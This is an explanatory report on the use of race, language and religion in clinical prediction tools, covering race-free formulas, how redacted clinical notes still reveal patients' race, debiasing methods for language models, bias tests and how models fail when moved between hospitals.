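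Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes how removing race and ethnicity from the calculations could change dialysis centres' ratings. Researchers calculated the ratings of 6,895 centres both ways, using data from 2017 to 2020. Without race and ethnicity, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse category. The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients almost disappeared.

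Suppose that 18 patients die at a centre where the full formula expects 16 deaths, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.13. If the formula without race expects 18 deaths, the ratio falls to 1.00 and the centre looks average, even though the same number of patients died.

The results imply that the full formula predicts fewer deaths among Black dialysis patients than among otherwise similar patients, so leaving out race makes the centre look better. In the heart-surgery example the difference went the other way, and leaving out race made a surgeon with many Black patients look worse.

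Which ratings are fairer depends on why the disadvantaged dialysis centres had more deaths than expected. If their care was worse, the new ratings would hide this from patients choosing a centre. If the extra deaths were due to poverty and other conditions outside the centres' control, the old ratings were unfair to the centres. The simulation cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also used old data, and Medicare has not made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

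Ending the collection of race data is harder to reverse than dropping race from a formula while keeping it in the records. The researchers could compare the two sets of ratings only because the 2017–2020 records included race, and a similar study of patients who start dialysis now would need another source of race data. Kidney specialists object in Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* that without federal data on race, nobody can track whether Black and Hispanic patients are getting better access to treatment.

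### How far medicine has removed race

A growing number of specialties and institutions have been moving away from tools that use race in recent years, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 brief from the American health policy organisation KFF. For example, the national heart-risk calculator had only made its racial adjustment optional when KFF published an older overview, *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, but the PREVENT formula in the 2026 guideline has no such adjustment.

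Many other tools still use race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators with race or ethnicity as an input. AONL's *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change*, from an American organisation of nurse leaders, explains that medical trainees often volunteer to do the work of removing race. The California Health Care Foundation says removal is difficult because clinicians, software vendors, medical societies and insurers each control part of the process.

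Hospitals can take years to adopt a new formula after a medical society changes it. The kidney equation without race dates from 2021, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

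A coalition of Philadelphia-area health systems removed racial adjustments from its tests of kidney and lung function, its calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean and its guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Axios' *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (2024) reports that the kidney change had moved more than 720 patients up the transplant lists, and that 63 of them had received a kidney.

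Doctors can also replace the measurement that made race seem necessary. The usual kidney formula relies on creatinine, a waste product whose level depends partly on muscle mass. Muscle has less effect on the level of cystatin C, a protein, and the debate over race has made measuring it more common, according to Undark. Measuring cystatin C addresses the old conjecture about muscle and also improves estimates for elderly and thin patients of any race.

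Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time Black patients had already lost. In 2023, the national transplant network began adjusting waiting times to correct this. Hospitals needed to know patients' race to make the adjustment, because the old formula had delayed only Black patients. Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026), a law firm's summary of a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports that the transplant rate among Black candidates then rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no loss of access for other groups. The study found an association, so other changes in transplantation over the same period may account for part of the increase.

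## How clinical notes reveal a patient's group, and how that information can be reduced

Clinical notes can reveal a patient's language, religion or race even after those fields are deleted from the record. A nurse may have written that a patient speaks Russian, keeps kosher or reads the Bible, and a model trained on the notes can use those words much as it would use the fields. Redaction deletes such words, but a model can often still guess the patient's group from the remaining text.

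*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of how clinical notes reveal a patient's race. The researchers collected nurses' notes on 28,032 patients at the Boston hospital where the MIMIC-III data were gathered and 29,807 patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. All of the patients had reported their race as Black or White. To decide what to redact, the researchers trained a simple model to predict race from word counts, then read through its most predictive words and picked out the six that stated race outright: "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that hinted at race.

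They then trained new models on the redacted notes. The best one predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, and the AUC stayed above 0.7 in every hospital unit and illness group they checked. An earlier study of the Boston notes reached only 0.62, but it combined all non-White patients into one group, which probably made the patterns harder to detect.

These are some of the most predictive words that remained after redaction:

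| | Boston | New York |
|---|---|---|
| More likely Black | mongolian, members, stick, sickle, asthma | baptist, sickle, hypertension, mongolian, bible |
| More likely White | reddened, ecchymotic, russian, pale, husband | russian, hypothyroidism, kosher, hebrew, reddened |

Some of these words describe illnesses more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. "Mongolian" comes from "Mongolian spot", a bluish birthmark more common in babies with darker skin. "Members" comes from "family members", and "stick" from "difficult stick", meaning a patient whose veins are hard to find with a needle.

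Five of the New York words reveal religion, language or national origin: "baptist", "bible", "kosher", "hebrew" and "russian". Only "russian" was also among the top words in Boston. The five words remained in the notes because the researchers were redacting race, and they show that one group marker can reveal another. The study did not test how well a model can recover religion or language. A model could probably do this for some patients, and language may be easier because staff often mention interpreters, but this is an extrapolation.

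Other words reflect what nurses notice or choose to write. "Reddened", "pale" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) predicted that a patient was White, although nurses should record redness, paleness and bruising in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that staff miss these signs on darker skin, but they can't confirm this from their data. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In one example, a language model changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence calling the patient's family loving and caring.

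Longer word lists removed only some of the information about race. When the researchers also removed the common skin-related words from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.83 to 0.76. When they instead removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, it fell to 0.73. The remaining information is spread thinly over thousands of ordinary words, so no list of reasonable length would remove it all.

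### Could a doctor tell?

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 doctors to guess the race of ten Boston patients from redacted notes. Half of the patients were Black. The doctors were right 54% of the time, and in about three-quarters of cases they said their answer was a complete guess. They identified 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black patients, probably because they tended to answer "White" when in doubt. When they claimed to have some idea, they were right only 40% of the time.

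The researchers conclude that a doctor supervising a model could not tell whether it was relying on race. The survey supports this, but it is weaker evidence that the model can do something doctors can't. The researchers chose four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model did no better than the doctors on those ten notes. A random sample of notes would have allowed a fair comparison.

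Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond two American hospitals. UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, a summary of a Canadian study from February 2026, describes models that predict race from health care providers' notes. It links many of the differences in the models' performance between patient groups to how providers wrote the notes.

### From wording to treatment

A model's ability to infer race is not harmful in itself. To find out when it might lead to harm, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from Boston and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. They then made the treatment decisions favor White patients. With a gap of 10 percentage points, for example, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients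 were treated.

Next, they trained a model to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition. Race was not an input, but the model still recommended treatment less often for Black patients. About a third of the treatment gap in the training data carried over through the redacted text. A 10-point gap in the data led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points. The researchers think the rest may have been lost because the model could infer race only imperfectly.

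This is label bias reaching a model through the text. The simulation isolates the bias well because the researchers assigned the condition at random and the wording of the notes had no medical connection to treatment. In real notes, the words that hint at race also describe how ill the patient is, so the same bias is harder to detect and harder to remove without losing useful information.

### Rewriting the notes

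A word list misses phrases that nobody thought to include, and it often deletes too much. If it removes "black" wherever the word occurs, "black stools", a warning sign of internal bleeding, becomes "stools". A language model can take context into account, so some developers now use one to rewrite the notes.

In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) removed group details from clinical notes for a model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Their main dataset has 10,000 retinal images, each paired with a short clinical note. They used Qwen, a language model, to rewrite each note without the patient's race, gender, ethnicity, preferred language or age, and then to write five more versions with some of these details filled in at random. A note about a 28-year-old white, non-Hispanic woman without glaucoma became one sentence saying that the patient did not have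 glaucoma. One of the random versions described her as 58 years old and Spanish-speaking.

Training rewards the model for representing two versions of the same patient's note similarly and different patients' notes differently. A preferred language that changes at random from version to version doesn't help match them, so the model gradually learns to ignore it.

The researchers combined this with adversarial training of the part of the model that handles images. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's race, gender, ethnicity and language from the main model's internal representation, and the main model is adjusted to make those predictions fail. The researchers also added a penalty for any statistical dependence between the image features and the group markers.

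The table shows the effect on glaucoma detection. The gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of patients flagged, averaged over race, gender, ethnicity and language. The figure for the unmodified model is the average of the four gaps reported in the paper.

| Version | AUC | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.684 | 7.1 |
| Rewritten notes only | 0.707 | 9.9 |
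| Adversarial training only | 0.703 | 8.6 |
| Both | 0.750 | 7.0 |
| Both, plus the dependence penalty | 0.740 | 5.1 |

Neither method narrowed the gap alone, and only the full combination clearly did. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the single-method gaps varied by more than 5 points between runs, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable.

For preferred language, the full version reduced the gap from 10.1 to 7.9 points. The AUC rose from 0.687 to 0.745 for English speakers, from 0.563 to 0.680 for Spanish speakers and from 0.592 to 0.617 for speakers of other languages. The gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients widened from 5.3 to 7.3 points. Trying to hide race and language without the other two markers gave an AUC of only 0.619, compared with 0.733 for hiding race alone. Elhabebe and colleagues suggest that the two goals interfered with each other because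 glaucoma is unevenly distributed across both racial and language groups in their data. A smaller gap in the share flagged is also not always fairer, because if one group has more glaucoma, a good model should flag more of its members.

The method did not reduce accuracy on these American patients. It lowered performance when the researchers adapted the models to 1,158 images from Egypt, where the full version had an AUC of 0.717 and the unmodified model 0.751.

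These results are weak evidence about models that predict from notes alone, because here the final prediction comes from the image. The rewriting also removed age, a major risk factor for glaucoma. An image may show signs of a patient's age, but a model given only the rewritten note would not have that information. The study's measure of success is the size of the gaps in predictions, which can shrink even if the model's internal representation still reveals the patient's language. Checking for this would require training a new model to predict language from the representation, much as Adam and colleagues trained models to predict race from redacted notes.

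Results like these also depend on the type of model. UHN reports that adding fairness rules reduced bias in some of the Canadian models but lowered accuracy in others.

### Subtracting a direction

Developers can change the numbers that represent the text instead of the text itself. Many older language-processing systems store each word as a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and give similar numbers to words used in similar ways. The differences between the embeddings of words such as "black" and "white" define a direction associated with race, and developers can remove that direction from the embeddings of all other words.

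Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, applied this to clinical notes from MIMIC-III. If *w* is a word's embedding and *w*<sub>B</sub> is the part of it that lies along the bias directions, the new embedding is

*w*′ = (*w* − *w*<sub>B</sub>) / ‖*w* − *w*<sub>B</sub>‖

The division rescales the result to length 1. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the bias direction lies along the first. Subtracting (3, 0) leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Once the same steps are applied to every word, the first number is always 0 and can no longer distinguish between words.

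Chen and colleagues used the new embeddings to predict deaths in hospital and 25 acute conditions. Error rates generally became more equal between groups. Another method, which adjusts the finished predictions separately for each group, made error rates more equal still but lowered the AUC. Subtracting the direction raised the AUC for some conditions, but the researchers stress that this did not happen consistently.

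Subtraction removes only the directions that the developers have found, so a model may still be able to infer race from a combination of other words, such as "sickle", "asthma" and "baptist". The title of a 2019 paper on gender by Gonen and Goldberg, which Chen and colleagues cite, says that such methods cover up bias in word embeddings without removing it.

### Editing a large language model

Large language models are harder to edit because they represent the same word differently in different sentences. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to edit one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A feature's topic can depend on the text. For example, one feature labelled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart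 valve replacements in hospital notes.

One study ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, but a single feature distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller version and 0.72 in the larger one. The feature responded to the words "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

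When the researchers artificially strengthened this feature, the share of cases in which the models predicted that a patient would become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The size of the increase is not a reliable measure of the effect, because the researchers chose the strength of the edit partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The difference between the two features is more informative. So is the fact that none of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, since a hospital that checked for racial bias by reading them would have found no sign of it.

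Switching off the feature worked well in a simple task. When the smaller version was asked to invent patients who abuse cocaine, 88% of them were Black. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%.

Switching off race-related features in the models hardly reduced the racial gap in their answers about real notes. Researchers inserted either "African-American" or "white" into the notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. For uterine fibroids, the odds of a "yes" were on average about 1.67 times as high with "African-American" as with "white", and still about 1.58 times as high after the researchers switched off nine race-related features. In three of five tasks, switching off such features had no effect on the racial gap. It also barely changed the models' answers in general.

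A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, narrowing the gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, about cocaine, it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for White patients.

An earlier study helps to explain why race is hard to switch off. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had the language model OLMo invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% of whom were women. When they copied the model's internal activity for the word "Male" into a single layer and doubled its strength, all of the invented patients were men. Information about race was more spread out, so editing one layer had a smaller effect, and editing eleven neighbouring layers at once worked better but still not completely. If information about race is mixed in with information about illness, as Ahsan and Wallace suspect,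 removing all the information about race would damage the medical content as well.

### Changing one phrase

In a phrase-swapping test, the tester changes only the words that state the patient's group, for example by inserting "African-American" or "white" into the same note, and compares the predictions. Because the rest of the note stays the same, a consistent difference must come from those words. The test does not detect the indirect route that Adam and colleagues found, because it leaves words such as "husband" and "reddened" unchanged, so a model can pass it and still treat groups differently.

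In an early test on clinical notes, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021, *What Do You See in this Patient?*) changed the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and ran the notes through three language models that predict diagnoses and death in hospital. All three predicted a slightly lower risk of death when a note described the patient as transgender. The most accurate model gave these patients an average risk of 32.6%, compared with 33.5% for women and 33.3% for men. The training data contained only seven transgender patients, and the researchers think the models predicted a lower risk because most of those patients were young. A model that has learned to associate being transgender with lower risk would underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

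The three models had nearly the same accuracy, with AUCs for death between 0.83 and 0.84, but the changes affected their predictions very differently. Age had almost no effect on one model's predictions unless the patient was over 90. The most accurate model was also the most sensitive to gender. An AUC is therefore little help in judging how a model uses a marker.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (September 2026) applied a similar test to six language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. They began each of 150 questions from an American medical exam with a sentence about a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, the model chose a different answer than it had without the sentence.

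That figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random, and the paper does not report how often an answer changed when the question stayed the same. The added sentences also caused confusion. One case opened with a 45-year-old white man and continued with a 25-year-old woman, so a changed answer there may simply be due to the garbled question. The rates for the individual models also average 36%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20.3%.

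MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was the most accurate (87.1%) and changed its answers least often (16.0%). OpenBioLLM was the least accurate (55.0%) and changed its answers most often (59.3%). This difference may have little to do with bias, because a model that is guessing will often change its answers for reasons unrelated to the patient's group.

A better test would run each question several times unchanged to measure random variation. It would also add a medically irrelevant phrase, such as "left-handed", to see how much any extra phrase matters. The results would be evidence that the model reacts to race only if mentioning race changed the answers more than either repetition or the irrelevant phrase did.

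### A marker and nothing else

Another approach, which Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call demographic prior probing, is to give a language model a group marker and no medical facts. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender and asked about the risk of type 2 diabetes.

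In the United States, diagnosed diabetes is most common among Black adults and least common among White adults. The model's output sometimes matched this pattern and sometimes reversed it, citing the US public health agency as the source. Its output was also inconsistent about whether men or women have the higher risk. The researchers had set the model to always select the most probable wording, so random variation can't explain the contradictions.

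Language models predicted diabetes better overall when their input included demographic details. The gain might reflect real differences in risk between groups, but a model whose output about those differences is inconsistent is an unreliable source for them. Chaturvedi and colleagues had also matched patients with and without diabetes on age, gender and race, so the details alone should have helped little. The effect on fairness differed between datasets. Adding the details widened the gaps between racial groups and between genders in one hospital's data, but in the Boston data it narrowed the gender gap, reduced the model's tendency to favour Black patients and increased its tendency to favour Asian patients.

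A language model's associations can differ from those in the notes it learned from. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) studied ClinicalBERT, a model trained on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, varied the patient's race and gender, and measured the probability the model assigned to certain words. "Refused" was about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, yet the model assigned it a lower probability in sentences about a Black woman than in the same sentences about a White man. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the notes.

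The evidence is too weak to support Soetan's conclusion that the model mostly creates its own bias instead of inheriting it. The paper gives the number of significant results as 32 in one place and 17 in another. There is also a simpler explanation: few notes state race, so the model may have learned what tends to appear near the word "Black", which could differ from what appears in Black patients' notes as a whole. Still, the results are a reason not to predict a language model's behaviour from word counts in its training data.

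Researchers can also retrain the model each time they add a marker. Karim, Pias and colleagues did this in *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions* with three kinds of model that predict death in intensive care, including a language model that read the measurements as text. Adding race hardly changed overall accuracy, but in the MIMIC-III data the share of deaths among Asian patients that a model correctly predicted fell by up to 41.9%. Judging by the overall rates, the test set contained only about a dozen deaths among Asian patients, so the drop may reflect changed predictions for only a few people.

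None of these tests changed a patient's religion or preferred language. The closest evidence on language is an older study by Zhang and colleagues, which van Aken and colleagues cite. It found that models trained on MIMIC-III notes missed more cases in some groups than in others, including groups defined by language, and often did better for the majority. That study compared different patients, so other differences between them could explain the gap. A phrase-swapping test for language would be easy to run by adding "Tamil-speaking" to a few thousand notes and checking whether the predictions change. A similar test for religion would first have to exclude cases in which religion affects treatment, because a different prediction may be correct in those cases.

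### When redaction removes a medical fact

Some phrases reveal a patient's group and also contain something that a doctor or a model needs to know. The examples below are invented.

| Original note | After redaction | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witness, declines red cells | declines red cells | Nothing needed for treatment |
| Jehovah's Witness, see consent form | see consent form | A reason to ask about transfusion |
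| On insulin, fasting for Ramadan | On insulin, fasting | That the fast is repeated daily for a month |
| Consent taken through Russian interpreter | Consent taken through interpreter | Which interpreter to book next time |
| Mongolian spot on lower back | spot on lower back | That the mark is a birthmark and not a bruise |

The first two rows show that the harm from redacting a patient's religion depends on what the nurse wrote. The religion can be removed if the note also records the refusal of blood, but otherwise redaction removes the only hint that the patient may refuse it. This hint has become less reliable since the Jehovah's Witnesses relaxed their rules, but it is still a good reason to ask the patient.

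Rewriting carries a different risk, because a language model told to remove everything related to religion might reasonably treat the refusal as related and delete the whole line. The new note would read smoothly, so readers might not notice the omission. Before using such a tool, a hospital should test it on a sample of notes that mention refused treatments, fasting or interpreters, and check that those facts are still there.

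In the New York maternity study, about a third of the patients who refused blood products were Jehovah's Witnesses, a far higher share than among patients in general. "Declines red cells" is therefore a strong proxy for religion, and no method can hide the religion completely while keeping the refusal. For a model that predicts death from bleeding, though, losing the refusal would be much worse than revealing the religion.

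The safest way to protect such facts is to record them separately before redacting the notes. A hospital can have fields for refused treatments, planned fasting and the need for an interpreter, and let the model use those. It can also redact only the copy of the notes that the model reads, so doctors and nurses still have the original. Keeping the original does not help if staff rely on summaries that a language model wrote from the redacted copy.

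Developers can go further and give a model only the medical facts in the notes. The main model of Chaturvedi and colleagues does roughly this. Software extracts problems, tests, treatments and other clinical events from each note, along with the order in which they happened, and the model uses them to predict diabetes. It had an AUC of 0.72 at one hospital and 0.67 in the Boston data, compared with 0.65 and 0.64 for the best language model that read the notes themselves. This shows that a model can predict diabetes without most of the wording, but it was not a test of redaction, because the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

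The extraction model's errors were still unequal, even though race was not an input and most of the words that might hint at it were gone. In the Boston data, the share of diabetes cases it caught was 37 percentage points lower among Asian patients than among other patients. The whole test set had only 291 patients, few of them Asian, so the exact figure is uncertain.

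## Why a marker may help in one hospital and mislead in another

Most of the studies so far tested a model at the hospitals that supplied its training data. But hospitals often use models developed elsewhere, or keep a model for years while their patients and services change. The patients or practices may then differ from those the model was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Group markers are especially vulnerable to this shift because "Russian" in the language field may refer to elderly long-term residents in one city and young families in another.

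A model trained at hospital A to predict an outcome *Y* from a marker *Z* and other inputs *X* estimates P<sub>A</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *Z*), the probability of the outcome among A's patients with those inputs. Hospital B may have a different mix of patients, so that P<sub>A</sub>(*X*, *Z*) ≠ P<sub>B</sub>(*X*, *Z*). An accurate model stays accurate there if patients with the same inputs still have the same risk. But if the relation between inputs and outcome also differs, so that P<sub>A</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) ≠ P<sub>B</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *Z*), the model's predictions are wrong at B.

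### One language, two hospitals

Hospital A is the invented hospital that offered follow-up to patients with a risk above 12%. Of its 5,000 patients, 1,000 speak a minority language and have a 20% risk of a complication, compared with 8% for the rest. Suppose hospital B has the same number of patients and the same number of minority-language speakers. The speakers at A are mostly elderly, but those at B are mostly recent migrants of working age, and their risk is 8%. A model trained on A's patients predicts a 20% risk for the speakers at B, two and a half times their true risk.

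In this example, age accounts for the whole difference. At both hospitals, 24% of patients over 65 and 4% of younger patients have a complication, whatever their language. At hospital A, 80% of the minority-language speakers are over 65, so their average risk is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%. At hospital B, only 20% are over 65, so their average risk is 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8%. Among the other patients, 20% are over 65 at both hospitals, so their average risk is also 8%.

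The table shows the net benefit of three models, all trained at A.

| Input | Net benefit at A | Net benefit at B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 91 | −45 |
| Neither language nor age | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 218 | 136 |

The language field helps at hospital A, but at hospital B it does more harm than good, because the hospital makes 920 unnecessary offers to reach 80 people. The model that uses age works at both hospitals, and adding language to it would change nothing.

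Whether the relation between language and risk changes from one hospital to the other depends on which inputs the model has. If the model leaves out age, the risk associated with the language falls from 20% to 8%. If it includes age, patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals, and only the mix of patients differs. Measuring the cause of the risk can therefore prevent the shift from harming the model's predictions.

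A different mix of patients can still change the error rates. The model that includes age flags everyone over 65. At hospital A, it misses 4% of complications among minority-language speakers and 40% among other patients. At hospital B, it misses 40% in both groups. The gap of 36 percentage points disappears even though every predicted risk is exactly right at both hospitals. A gap could appear in the same way, so different gaps at two hospitals don't necessarily mean that the model's predictions are wrong.

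### Boston and Stanford

Links between markers and outcomes can reverse between hospitals in real data too. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, compared intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, in Boston, with patients at Stanford in California. In Boston, 8.1% of Hispanic patients' stays and 12.9% of White patients' stays ended in death in hospital. At Stanford the figures were 11.4% and 8.7%. A model trained on the Boston data with ethnicity as its only input would wrongly predict higher mortality for White patients at Stanford. These rates are not adjusted for age or illness, so the reversal might shrink or vanish in a model with good clinical inputs.

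A marker can be informative in one dataset and nearly useless in another. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports death rates for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients that ranged from 7% to 13% in MIMIC-III but only from 8% to 9% in a database covering many American hospitals.

*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) contains a close parallel to the invented example. Among heart-failure patients in Boston, the Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group had a median age of 78, and 13% of their hospital stays ended in death. At Stanford, the group's median age was 61 to 63, depending on the period, and 3% to 4% of stays ended in death. Age probably explains part of the difference. However, the Boston data contain only 45 stays for this group, so 13% is about six deaths.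 Death was also more common among White patients in Boston (8%) than at Stanford (5%).

### Rare categories, different codes and new services

A category can also be rare where a model is trained and common where it is used, a problem those 45 stays illustrate. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's error in each group into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from causes nobody measured, bias from a type of model that can't fit the group's pattern, and variance from which patients happened to be in the training data. Variance is typically largest for small groups, and it is the part that training on more patients can reduce. They describe a group's error as roughly α*n*<sup>−β</sup> + δ, where *n* is the number of training patients and δ is the error that would remain however many there were. If β is 0.5, four times as many patients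 halve the first term.

A language that never occurred in the training data has no coefficient in the model. Depending on the settings, common software either stops with an error or treats the patient as a member of the reference group, which is often English speakers.

Hospitals also fill in the same field differently. In the health system studied in *Limited English Proficiency and Sepsis Mortality by Race and Ethnicity*, patients state their preferred language at registration, and staff can correct it at any later contact. Sicker patients come more often and have more chances to get a wrong entry corrected, so their entries may be more accurate. This difference would not arise if staff recorded language only once. For religion, "none" may mean that a patient has no religion or that nobody asked, and a model has no information about which practice a new hospital follows.

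Missing entries are just as hard to transfer between hospitals. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, studied 64,015 intensive care patients in Boston. Among the 347 whose language was unknown, 23.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% overall. If this is because very ill patients cannot answer questions, "unknown" would predict little at a hospital where clerks skip the question when busy. A missing entry could also indicate where a patient was treated, as a blank ethnicity entry weakly indicated treatment in Brooklyn in the NYU Langone data.

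The relation between a marker and risk can also change within one hospital, for example when a new interpreter service lowers patients' risk below what an older model predicts. If the service helps few patients, the model's overall accuracy may barely change, so the hospital has to track accuracy for each group separately.

*KAISEN* (2026) tests CUSUM, a method for detecting changes in the gap in error rates between groups. It keeps a running total of how far the gap departs from its usual level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A lower limit detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The researchers describe their work as an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

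### Gaps between groups at a single hospital

In *Disparities in Social Determinants among Performances of Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained 16 models to predict death in hospital among 5,783 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models used age and two scores of how ill the patient was. Logistic regression, a standard model, had an AUC of 0.78 overall but only about 0.46 for Spanish speakers, which is worse than guessing. The study did not test the models at another hospital.

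That figure is based on 39 test patients, and probably about five of them died. The drop was statistically significant in 13 of the 16 models, but all the models used the same inputs and the same 39 people, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it seems. Wang and colleagues also found significant drops for Asian and Hispanic patients. They found few or no significant differences by insurance type.

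Ellen and colleagues had far more patients from the same hospital and found a much smaller gap. They tested an updated version of one of the two severity scores. Its AUC was 0.73 for patients who spoke a language other than English and 0.77 for English speakers, a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07). The two studies are not fully comparable, because Ellen and colleagues grouped all languages other than English together and included patients without sepsis, but a modest gap is still more believable than one of 0.32.

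Insurance made a larger difference in their data. The AUC was 0.82 for patients on Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes, and 0.73 for those on Medicare. They attribute the lower figure mainly to age, because Medicare mostly covers people over 65.

Neither study used language or insurance as an input. Both show that a model can rank patients less well in some groups than in others, but not whether adding the marker would help or whether the gaps would be the same elsewhere.

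### Models moved to new patients

*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) describes models trained separately at ten American hospitals to predict death among intensive care patients, each then tested at every hospital. Race was not an input. The median AUC was 0.80, but the share of deaths the models missed typically differed by 9.3 percentage points between minority patients and others. For half of the hospital pairs, this gap was between 4.6 and 16.8 points. The missed share was sometimes higher among minority patients and sometimes lower, and neither AUC nor calibration showed which hospitals had large gaps.

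Chance inflates these gaps. One hospital had only 74 minority patients. At the death rates typical of the study's hospitals, three to seven of them would have died, so one more missed death would change the error rate by at least 14 percentage points. A changed mix of patients may also have contributed. The study is therefore good evidence that hospitals need to check the model's accuracy for each group locally, but it is not evidence about whether race belongs in the model.

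Röösli and colleagues took a well-known model built on MIMIC-III data from Boston, again without group markers as inputs, and tested it on Stanford's patients. In Boston it ranked Medicaid patients less accurately than privately insured ones, but this gap disappeared at Stanford. Its predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients at both hospitals. Nobody could have known from the Boston data alone which gap would also appear at Stanford.

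In their heart-failure study, Kumar and Rose tested whether methods meant to make a model fairer still work at another hospital or in later years. They gave small racial and ethnic groups more weight in training, repeated their records or added computer-generated patients. They trained models on patients from Boston or on Stanford patients from 2016–2019, then tested them on 37,008 Stanford hospital stays from 2021–2024. None of the methods reliably raised the AUC within groups, and some appeared to lower it. Artificial patients based on a group's 45 original stays can't add facts about the group that those stays did not contain.

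Race was an input in only one of the equations the researchers tested, an older formula that gives Black patients a lower risk than otherwise identical patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 overall and by group, and the new models trained at Stanford did better in every group. The formula also had fewer inputs and came from patients treated in 2005–2007, so its worse performance is not evidence against using race. The new models were not good enough to rely on either, because without the added weight or records they detected fewer than 5% of deaths at the chosen thresholds.

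The largest test used medical images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied models that can infer a patient's race, sex and age from an image alone. The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston and tested on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The researchers measured fairness as the difference between groups in the share of ill patients a model missed.

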